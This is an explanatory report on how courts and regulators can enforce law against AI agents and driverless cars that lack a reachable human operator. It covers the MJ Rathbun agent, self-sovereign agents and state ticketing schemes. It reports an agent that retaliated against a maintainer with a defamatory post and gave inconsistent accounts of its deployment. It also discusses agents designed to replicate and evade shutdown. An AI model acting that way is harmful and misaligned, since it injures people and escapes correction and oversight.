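# How existing enforcement can reach AI agents that have no human operator

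## What does it mean for an AI agent to have no human operator?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as driving, paying or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Many agents run on the same large language models as chatbots. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls a language model a "copilot", which produces content on request, and an agent an "autopilot", which takes an open-ended goal from a user, plans how to reach it, and carries out the plan using search engines, spreadsheets or other software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adds in its definition that agents adapt to changing inputs, so an agent's behaviour a year after launch may differ from what its maker saw at launch.

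Existing enforcement needs an addressee, meaning the person or thing it is directed at. A police officer gives a ticket to a driver, or a judge orders a factory to stop polluting. When software misbehaves, the natural addressee is its operator, the person or company that runs the system and can direct or stop it. But "no human operator" can describe at least three different situations, and a remedy that works in one may be useless in another.

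### Known, hidden and missing operators

The easiest case is one where no human is present but everybody knows which company runs the system. Driverless cars are the main example, and the company behind them has an office, a bank account and usually a permit it wants to keep. In a 2026 client alert, the law firm Baker McKenzie expects US courts and regulators to look generally to the people and companies behind an agent. The alert cites a 2025 California statute under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, so the statute doesn't settle who pays.

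An agent can also have a hidden operator. Somebody set it up and can switch it off, but either outsiders don't know who that person is, or the person lives beyond the reach of their courts.

The last type is the ownerless agent, which keeps running although no living person or existing organisation owns or controls it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes three ways this can happen: the owner dies, the owner loses the cryptographic keys that give access to the agent, or the agent belongs to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose members gradually leave. A DAO is a group that uses blockchain software and token votes to control its rules and money.

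Someone who has lost the keys to an agent can still be sued but cannot obey an order to stop it. Someone who has died leaves an estate, and the agent may legally pass to heirs who have never heard of it. In both situations, owning the agent no longer means controlling it. A claim for money requires an owner or an asset, while an order to stop requires someone with control, so an agent can be out of reach for one purpose and not for the other.

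### The steps of an enforcement action

Any enforcement action, from a parking fine to a fraud trial, follows roughly the same steps. Somebody detects a breach and links it to a particular system. The authority or claimant finds a party to act against and notifies it. A court or agency decides the case, then imposes a sanction that must either hurt that party enough to matter or stop the conduct directly.

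Courts are reluctant to bind someone who never heard of a claim, because that person could not answer it. If a defendant received notice and stayed away, the court can usually enter judgment by default.

| Step | Known operator | Hidden operator | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the breach | Works | Works | Works |
| Link it to a system | Usually easy, from number plates, accounts or logs | Possible where the agent keeps one account; harder if it changes names | Same as for a hidden operator |
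| Find an addressee | The company | Fails unless a platform, host or payment firm can identify the operator | Fails, because there is nobody to identify |
| Give notice | Ordinary post or a registered representative | Public posts or messages to the agent, which the operator may never read | Messages reach only software |
| Decide | Possible, though the rule may be written for a human driver or employee | Difficult while the defendant has no name | No defendant, unless the law allows a claim against a thing |
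| Impose a sanction | Fines, damages, loss of a permit; the amount may be too small to matter | Blocking accounts or servers; the operator can start again | Nobody to punish, though money and servers may be within reach |

When the operator is known, enforcement runs into trouble late in the sequence, because the rule fits poorly or the fine is too small to matter much to a large company. In the other two columns, enforcement fails at the search for someone to enforce against. More investigation can identify a hidden operator, but an ownerless agent has no operator to find. An investigator often can't tell which case he is facing, since no operator comes forward in either.

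### Some legal vocabulary

Civil cases concern private rights and losses. The claimant asks for compensation, called damages, or for an order that the other side do or stop something. In common-law countries, the claimant generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for a fine or prison. Traffic tickets have features of both, and jurisdictions classify them differently.

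Under a fault rule, defendants are liable only if they acted carelessly or intentionally. Strict liability applies regardless of fault or intent, so a tiger's keeper is liable if it mauls someone, even if the fence was good. Most serious crimes require a mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to apply to software.

The remaining distinction is between actions against a person and actions against a thing. An action in personam is against a person, and the judgment binds that person. This includes any legal person, meaning anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and instead attribute liability to developers, deployers or operators. An action in rem is against a thing, such as a ship, and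 the court satisfies the judgment from that thing. If a ship's owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship sold to pay it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) explains that this practice exists because shipowners are often foreign or hidden behind shell companies, which makes a suit in personam close to futile. The paper proposes treating some AI agents in a similar way.

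Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but there must still be someone to pay the damages. An action in rem is brought against property, so it can proceed without such a person if the property is worth seizing and the court can get hold of it.

### MJ Rathbun: an agent with a hidden operator

The clearest account of a hidden operator comes from the agent's target, Scott Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts from February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. An AI agent submitted code through an account called MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

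The agent then searched through his past contributions and personal information and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, with his name in the title. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the episode to 11 February and lists the deployer as unknown.

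The post was public, so detecting it took no effort. Linking it to a system was also easy because the agent kept using one account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Shambaugh worked out from the account's activity log that the agent had run for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

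The search for a person or company to hold responsible failed. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on a personal computer without registering. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, required only an unverified X account. No company could turn the agent off. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed it was responsible in theory, but that finding out whose computer it ran on was "impossible". Asking the agent did not help either, because in one comment it both referred to guidance from its operator and claimed to have deployed itself.

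Publicity ended the deadlock. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, and afterwards sent it mostly replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent relayed the angry reactions, the operator replied that it should act more professionally. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

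Nobody can check most of this, and an anonymous operator has good reason to play down their role. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Which of these is true would matter a great deal in a prosecution, because in the scenario Shambaugh considers most likely, no human meant to attack anyone. It might not matter much in a claim for compensation, since an operator can owe damages for carelessness as well as malice.

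Shambaugh, a private person working from public data, could not identify the agent's operator within a week or so. What a court could have done is still an open question. His posts mention no lawsuit and no subpoena to GitHub, the model providers or the host of the virtual machine, any of which might have held a name or a payment record. He also found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. His phrase "zero traceability" therefore seems too strong, as does the conclusion that such agents are beyond the law. In the end he asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account went quiet. There was no order or penalty, and the operator is still anonymous.

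### How well documented is the ownerless agent?

So far there are working components, prototypes and a good deal of speculation about AI agents with no human operator, but no confirmed case of an agent that kept running after its owner was gone and caused serious harm.

Qu and colleagues study what they call self-sovereign agents, which pay for their own operation and need no continuing human involvement, and they acknowledge the "current absence" of complete ones. They arrange the route to such an agent in four levels. At the lowest, a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by revoking its credentials. An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers its costs:

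E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, rented computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent can still be tied to one host, and shutting down that machine may disable it however much money it has. At the third level, it copies itself to new machines and survives as long as it makes copies faster than others can take them down. At the fourth level, it also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change.

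The evidence that agents can earn money is mixed. Qu and colleagues cite a builder who reported that an agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard, but that result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Existing systems with some of the required traits include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. Qu and colleagues say most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies.

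Some developers want to build agents that need no human operator. A developer who goes by Sigil states this ambition in the documentation for Automaton, agent software that is meant to pay for its own computing with "No human operator required". But according to the same page, Sigil is buying more servers for a hosting service called Conway Cloud, so at least one person could still shut the servers off.

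Hu and Fangting go furthest, in a paper they label speculative design. In their fictional scenario, a dead man's wallet goes on trading even though his heirs hold a death certificate and a court order. The mechanism is real enough, since a blockchain does not record a keyholder's death and payments continue as before. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but anyone can restart it by adding funds to the wallet, even decades later.

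Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that lost ownership is not yet a significant problem because owners usually identify themselves to collect the profits. He expects this could change once anonymous payment systems let people collect profits untraceably and escape tax on them. Such an agent would have a hidden operator and only look ownerless, but the tax office would have much the same trouble finding someone to tax as it would with a truly ownerless agent.

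An ownerless agent also needs fewer capabilities than a self-sovereign one. It need not copy itself, rewrite its code or even earn enough to cover its expenses. A full wallet and a server that accepts automatic payments would keep it running for months or years after its owner died. The scarcity of documented cases is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, particularly as an outsider would have trouble recognising such an agent.

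### A hypothetical: the newsletter that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and causes harm years after its owner has died. A more detailed version, also hypothetical, follows.

A man sets up an agent to write and sell a newsletter about the finances of small companies. Subscribers pay into a digital wallet, and the agent uses the wallet's keys to rent a server and pay for access to a language model. The man dies. None of his relatives knows about the agent, nobody else has the keys, and the agent keeps publishing the newsletter. Some years later, with $40,000 in the wallet, the agent publishes a false report that a parts supplier is insolvent. Customers cancel their orders, the supplier loses $100,000, and the report stays online.

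The supplier wants compensation and wants the report retracted. It knows which newsletter did the damage, so it can easily detect the breach and link it to a system. Its lawyers might ask a court to appoint an administrator for the dead man's estate, which would at least give the supplier someone to sue. But an administrator without the keys could not pay from the wallet or instruct the agent to retract anything. The company that rents out the server could stop the agent by switching off the machine, since this agent has never learned to copy itself, but that would leave the wallet untouched. Even if somebody seized every dollar in the wallet, the supplier would recover only 40% of its loss. The other $60,000 would have to come from a person or company that built, hosted or profited from the agent, if the law makes any of them liable.

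## Who gets the ticket when a car has no driver?

Early one Saturday in September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, were checking for drunk drivers when a driverless taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi was run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The officers pulled it over but wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). Instead, they contacted Waymo to report what they called a glitch. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law in 2026* (2025) dates the stop to 27 September.

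The department's Facebook post drew more than 500 comments, many from people angry that the police hadn't ticketed the company. Their anger was understandable, since the officers had watched the violation happen, had the car in front of them, and knew who ran it. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol explained that officers could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, but could leave a parking ticket with the vehicle.

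### Driver-based and owner-based tickets

Moving violations are offences committed by driving, such as speeding or running a red light. Many of California's rules against them are addressed to a driver. For example, a U-turn rule in Justia's *CA Veh Code § 22100.5* (2024) begins "No driver shall make a U-turn". FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* defines a driver as a person who drives a vehicle or has "actual physical control" of it. Nobody in the Waymo fitted that description, and software is not a person in law.

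The paperwork is also based on the assumption that a person is driving. A California traffic ticket is a notice to appear in court, and the code treats the motorist who receives it as under arrest. According to the section on such notices at FindLaw, the officer must write down the motorist's name and address, the offence, and when and where to appear. If the motorist has no licence or other good identification, the officer may ask for a thumbprint.

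Most parking offences in California instead carry a civil penalty, for which the registered owner and the driver are jointly liable, under another section of the state's code on FindLaw. The owner can avoid liability only by showing that somebody used the car without consent. An owner who pays may recover the money from the driver. The city doesn't need to identify the driver, so an officer can ticket an illegally parked driverless taxi like any other car.

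Owners are also responsible for some faults in the vehicle. Section 40001 of the code, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids an owner to put an unregistered or badly equipped car on the road. It also forbids an owner to direct a driver to break the law, but this rule, too, presupposes a driver, so it is of little use against a company whose taxis have none.

The San Francisco Police Department's *Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) told officers that driverless cars had to follow the rules of the road and that officers could stop them for violations. Officers could cite a safety driver if one was on board, but they could not issue a citation for a moving violation if the car was in driverless mode. They could still cite the owner for mechanical and registration faults and write parking tickets. After any stop, they had to file a report naming the responsible company and describing the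 violation.

*Police Can’t Write Tickets For Driverless Cars In California* (Alaniz, 2023) answers "No one" to the question of who gets the ticket. San Bruno officers reached the same result, although the San Francisco instructions did not bind them and had expired eight days before the U-turn.

The law was less certain than the police made it sound. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) called it an "open question" whether officers could cite a driverless car for a moving violation, and whom they could cite. A prosecutor could have argued that Waymo drives its cars by means of its software, since the Vehicle Code's definition of a person includes companies. Some traffic rules also don't mention a driver. The ban on U-turns in business districts, for example, begins "no person", as the law firm Shouse Law Group notes on its page about the offence.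 The news reports do not specify which U-turn rule the San Bruno car broke.

California law contained a definition of "operator" that seemed to fit. If nobody is in the driver's seat of an autonomous vehicle, its operator is the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage", according to the text of *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. For a driverless taxi, that is most plausibly the company. However, the definition applies only within the code's division on autonomous vehicles, and the U-turn rules are in another division. Somebody would have had to persuade a court to apply the definition to those rules, and a patrol officer with ticket forms designed for humans was poorly placed to try.

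### Whom other states name

A legislature can avoid this argument by stating who receives the ticket. Several US states have done so but picked different people. Their statutes generally refer to the automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver.

| Law | Who counts as the operator | Who receives the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 | The owner of the automated driving system | The same owner |
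| Texas, 2025 | The automated driving system | The vehicle's owner, or the company authorised to run it |
| Arizona, 2021 | The automated driving system | Whoever filed the required statement with the state |
| North Carolina, 2017 | Makes no difference to the ticket | The vehicle's registered owner |
| Georgia, 2017 | Whoever causes the car to travel with the system engaged | The same person |

Texas began in 2017 with a legal fiction that treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator when judging compliance with traffic law, even if the owner was nowhere near the car. The rule, which survives in FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, also treated the system itself as licensed to drive. Texas could leave its other traffic rules unchanged because the owner took the human driver's place in each of them.

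The fiction works well for a taxi company that owns both its cars and the systems in them. It is harder to apply to a car that a family buys from a dealer. The family may own the sensors and the computer but only have a licence to use the software, and the 2017 text does not explain who then owns the "system".

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced the rule. It makes the automated driving system the vehicle's operator, but any citation goes to the company running the vehicle under a state authorisation or, if there is no such company, to the vehicle's owner. A business needs the authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver, and it must give the state its contact details to get one. The police therefore have a name to put on the ticket, and the law no longer has to treat the company's owner or an absent employee as the driver.

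Under the 2025 rule, a family that bought a driverless car would get the ticket for an illegal turn caused by the manufacturer's software, which the family cannot rewrite. California's parking law lets an owner recover the penalty from the driver, but the Texas section on citations contains no comparable right against the manufacturer. The owner would have to rely on the purchase contract or general consumer law. The Texas section also specifies who receives the citation without stating that the recipient committed the offence, so courts would have to resolve that question.

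Arizona can ticket whoever vouched for the car. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, the automated driving system counts as the driver or operator when police assess compliance with traffic law. But before a fully autonomous car may run without a human driver, somebody must file a written statement that it can obey the state's traffic laws. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, the person who files that statement "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the car then breaks those laws. If a company never filed, police would have no signatory to ticket, but under the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, the department may immediately order the company to stop.

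North Carolina has the simplest rule. It makes the registered owner of a fully autonomous vehicle responsible for moving violations while the system is engaged, much as with parking offences. Georgia's definition, which resembles California's, is harder to apply because a passenger who presses a button to start the ride has arguably caused the car to travel. Georgia's legislators probably did not mean to make taxi passengers liable for speeding, but a court would have to interpret the definition to exclude them.

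All five rules depend on a record that somebody made before the violation, such as a title, a registration or a filing with the state. This works for driverless cars because a car without such a record is already illegal on most public roads, and the police can physically remove it. If the registered owner were a dissolved shell company, these states could still issue a ticket, but nobody would respond to it.

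### Why California chose a notice instead of a ticket

California nearly did the same. In 2024, Assemblymember Phil Ting introduced AB 1777 to treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". Under the version that the Assembly Committee on Transportation analysed, the manufacturer would have received the citation whenever the autonomous technology was engaged, even with somebody in the driver's seat. The manufacturer could have contested the citation and, if convicted, would have had 60 days to fix the technological error behind the violation.

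The committee's analysis had already identified two problems. A human driver who commits a moving violation collects points, which raise insurance premiums and can lead to a suspended licence, but it was unclear how points would apply to an autonomous vehicle. Companies also certify that their cars can follow all the rules of the road before California lets them deploy, so in theory a single citable offence would prove that a company had violated its permit.

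The decisive objection came from the Judicial Council, which runs California's state courts. Jasperson (2024) set out its position in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*. In his letter of 2 August, he called the traffic-court plan "not operationally viable". A manufacturer might not receive or answer a notice before the court began adding penalties for failure to appear and failure to pay. It was also unclear how the usual responses to unpaid fines (suspending a driving licence, garnishing wages or intercepting a tax refund) would work against a manufacturer. Jasperson also argued that an autonomous car's violation is a malfunction, and that a criminal-style court case is a slow way to alert the company that has to fix it.

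His last argument is the most persuasive. The worry about collecting the money seems exaggerated for a company such as Waymo, which has assets and needs the state's permission to operate. The worry about lost notices also applies mainly to other companies. Jasperson conceded that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) probably has accurate details for companies whose cars are fully autonomous, but he was less confident about manufacturers of ordinary cars with some autonomous features.

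Ting gave way on 23 August 2024, replacing the citations with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which goes to the DMV, not to a traffic court. The Judicial Council withdrew its opposition five days later. Ting told Mission Local (2024), a San Francisco news site, that tickets would have become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies, and that he wanted the DMV to have information it could use to make the roads safer. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union that represents commercial drivers, compared the notice to "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and a frequent critic of the industry, was also disappointed but welcomed the prospect of data that the companies had been keeping secret.

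Finn's complaint is fair as far as equal treatment goes, because a human who made the San Bruno U-turn would have faced a fine and perhaps points. The 60-day repair duty was also dropped along with the citations, and the final section on notices does not require a company to correct the behaviour that led to a notice. A later bill, AB 2193, would have sent citations to manufacturers, but CalMatters' *AB 2193* (2026) records that a committee held it back on 14 May 2026.

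### How the California notice works

The California DMV adopted its detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and police have been able to issue notices since 1 July. The department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that police could now "cite AV companies for moving violations". The word "cite" overstates this power, since a notice leads to neither a court date nor a fine.

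California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure for cars in commercial service. Any peace officer who observes an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance may issue a notice. The officer must identify the violation, its date, time and location, and the car's number plate, and must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. A bystander's video isn't enough for a notice, but the DMV may ask a company about incidents the public reports.

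An officer who stops the car leaves the notice where the registration and insurance papers are kept. The company must describe that place in its plan for dealing with emergency crews. The officer may also give the notice to a company representative who comes to the scene. An officer who sees a violation but doesn't stop the car has 72 hours to send copies to the DMV and the manufacturer.

The statute also counts a company as a "manufacturer" if it makes an existing vehicle autonomous by installing the technology. Waymo, rather than the original carmaker, therefore receives the notices for the cars it has converted.

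The manufacturer must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who reasonably believes that the car's driving presented a danger to others can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the manufacturer's deadline to 24 hours. The section sets no deadline for the DMV to review a notice or act on it, even one marked for priority review.

One weakness in the procedure for traffic stops is that an officer who leaves a notice in the car has no duty under the section to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the accused company to report its own alleged violation. The reporting deadline makes this slightly worse. By default it is 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but the statute lets the DMV choose another period, and the DMV chose to count from when the company receives the notice. If a notice sits in a taxi that keeps picking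 up passengers, the company could dispute when it received the notice. Hiding a notice would still be risky, because the officer knows about it and the police may have kept a record.

A company that failed to pass on a notice would also risk its permit if the DMV found out. In October 2024 Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported criticism that AB 1777 named no consequence for this failure. The DMV has since set one. According to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the 72-hour or 24-hour deadline may have its driverless testing or deployment permit restricted, suspended or revoked. For an ordinary breach of the deployment rules, the DMV must first give 30 days' written notice, and the company can ask for a hearing.

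California thus sets a clearer penalty for concealing a notice than for receiving one. Neither the statute nor the DMV's section on notices sets a fine for the traffic violation itself. Instead, the notice gives the DMV grounds to demand technical data about the car's sensors, recordings of the encounter with the officer, and the driving system's steering and braking commands. The DMV can also ask what the company has done to prevent a repeat. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024) said at the signing that, with enough data, the DMV could track vehicle safety better and adjust permits when necessary.

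A company can dispute a notice but has little formal procedure for doing so. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe and does not limit the manufacturer's ability to contest what happened or whether it happened. The DMV's section on notices provides no hearing and sets no deadline for objections. A company that disagrees with the officer would presumably explain why when the DMV asks for information, and could support its account with its own sensor recordings. It gets a formal hearing only if the DMV acts against its permit. The DMV's director, or a DMV official the director appoints, then hears the case.

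### Britain's authorised entities and licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car reaches the road. A vehicle must pass a legal test of whether it can drive itself safely and lawfully, and the government must authorise it. Each authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The entity must be of good repute and in good financial standing, so the authorities should not end up pursuing a company with no assets.

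Some authorised vehicles will still carry a human who must be ready to take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge and gives them immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. They also keep ordinary duties, such as making sure the car is insured. Under the Texas rule, by contrast, the owner of a private car could get the ticket for a mistake made entirely by the software.

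For journeys that need no such human, including driverless taxi rides, the Act provides for a licensed operator, a company that oversees the vehicle and deals with problems such as a breakdown in the middle of a junction. The operator may or may not be the same company as the authorised self-driving entity. If a taxi repeatedly ran red lights because of its software, the regulator would look first to the entity. If the taxi blocked a road for an hour because nobody was monitoring it, the regulator would more naturally pursue the operator.

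The Act uses the term "traffic infraction" for conduct by a self-driving vehicle that would be an offence or attract a penalty if a human were in control. The regulator can respond by ordering the company to correct the problem or make amends to those affected, by fining it, or by suspending or withdrawing its authorisation. Like California's regulators, British regulators will therefore have power over permits, but they will also have the financial penalty that California dropped. They won't need a traffic court to decide whether a company can be a driver.

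Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but much of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services could begin in spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and that it expected to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British police and regulators will have no authorised self-driving entity to hold responsible until at least then.

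## Do notices, fines and permit limits change how driverless fleets behave?

### Parking fines

Parking fines have the longest record of any sanction against driverless cars in California, because cities never had to identify a driver to issue one. According to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports a total of 8,309 tickets and $957,008 in fines, or about $115 per ticket. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024.

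Weekly tickets rose from about 11 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 145 in the first half of 2026. Much of that increase came from fleet growth. According to Gazetteer SF, Waymo had more than 800 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. But the fleet grew by roughly half while weekly tickets rose by about 80%, so the fines don't seem to have reduced parking violations per car. The comparison is rough because the fleet figures are snapshots and cover the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come from one city.

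The fines are also small. At 2026 rates they cost Waymo around $2 per car per day, so a single $20 fare would cover about ten days of fines for one car. Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars nationwide to 20,000 in 14 months, according to a Reuters report cited in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). That growth won't make the fines matter more, because fines and fares both increase with the number of cars.

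About a quarter of the tickets (2,038) were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. One address near Pier 39, a tourist attraction, accounted for 577. A human driver ticketed there every time would presumably stop using the spot, and a company that controls its cars' routes could keep all of them away from it. Waymo may eventually have done so, but the total doesn't show when the tickets were issued. Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli told Gazetteer SF that the company pays its tickets through a city programme for fleets and is working on its cars' parking.

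Parking fines for driverless cars are easy to collect. Maxwell reports that in November 2026 a Waymo drove around San Francisco with a ticket still stuck to its windscreen, but the city could bill the company anyway. To change where the cars stop, the city would have to charge more than Waymo gains by stopping there, or raise the fine for each repeat at the same address.

### Notices of noncompliance

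It is unclear how many notices of noncompliance police have issued since 1 July 2026, or what the DMV did with them. The notices carry no fine, so they can affect a fleet only if the company fixes problems voluntarily or the DMV takes action on its permit.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits in November, its first major action against the company after July, but that doesn't settle whether the notices matter. In justifying the order, department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited the incidents themselves and earlier attempts to correct the problem, but didn't say whether an officer had written a notice about any of the incidents. A fair test would require comparing the number of notices per mile for each type of violation before and after the company changed its software.

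### The November 2026 freeway restriction

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, lists six events in which its cars drove past signs closing the ramps and into roadworks, one in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. An internal safety committee at Waymo restricted freeway driving until the company had changed how its cars detected and responded to closures.

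On 18 May seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to the filing, the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owned every affected car, it could send them all new software without bringing them to a garage, and it had done so by 29 June.

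According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the cars returned to California and Arizona freeways in late July and early August.

The problem came back too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three match the DMV's account of three Waymos entering a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind California Highway Patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California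 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the two incidents to 5 and 6 November, which doesn't fit the recall documents.)

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November but did not announce the order until 17 November. Groveman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles kept entering active construction zones. That finding presumably allowed the department to act without the 30 days' notice it must give for an ordinary breach of its rules. The order restricted Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company could not keep its driverless cars on freeways by calling the trips tests.

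Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority in the last three. The company may have wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere, or it may have accepted that the fault was in software all its cars shared.

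Days later Waymo filed two more federal recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals. Waymo had fixed that with new software before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that as of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

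Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has set no date for their return. Waymo still offers rides on ordinary streets and tests its cars on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

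The order stopped the cars from driving into closed freeway lanes by keeping them off freeways. We won't know whether it also improves their driving until they return. The earlier recall is not an encouraging precedent. Waymo counted at least 13 entries into construction zones in April and May, and 11 incidents in under six weeks that autumn, after every car had received the new software. We can't tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

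The company now has to persuade the DMV that its cars are ready, which is the main change since the spring. In June the company made that decision itself. By its own account, it updated the software and began to resume freeway driving nine days later.

### The Cruise suspension

California had used a much harsher version of the same power against Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

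On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The two main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Two days after the suspension, the company halted driverless operations nationwide.

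Cruise never ran a driverless taxi service again. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. The suspension was not the only cause, but Cruise lost its main market and much of the public's trust within a month of the crash. The $1.5 million penalty it agreed to pay federal regulators for incomplete crash reports was minor by comparison.

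Waymo's restriction is narrower than Cruise's suspension, covering one type of road and leaving the rest of the business running. Waymo's incidents on closed freeway lanes that autumn caused no collisions or injuries, and the DMV hasn't publicly accused the company of hiding anything. If companies expect a limited restriction when they report a fault and a total suspension when they conceal one, they have a good reason to report. Two cases are too few to show that regulators will always behave this way, and the injuries in the Cruise case were severe enough that the DMV might have suspended the permits even if the company had been open from the start.

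The DMV can choose a response between these two. Under the rules that took effect in July 2026, it may limit a fleet's size, where its cars operate, how fast they go and in what conditions, as Maxwell notes. A court that fines a human driver can't set such precise limits, such as letting the driver stay on the road but avoid roadworks until they have learned to handle them safely.

### Emergency geofencing

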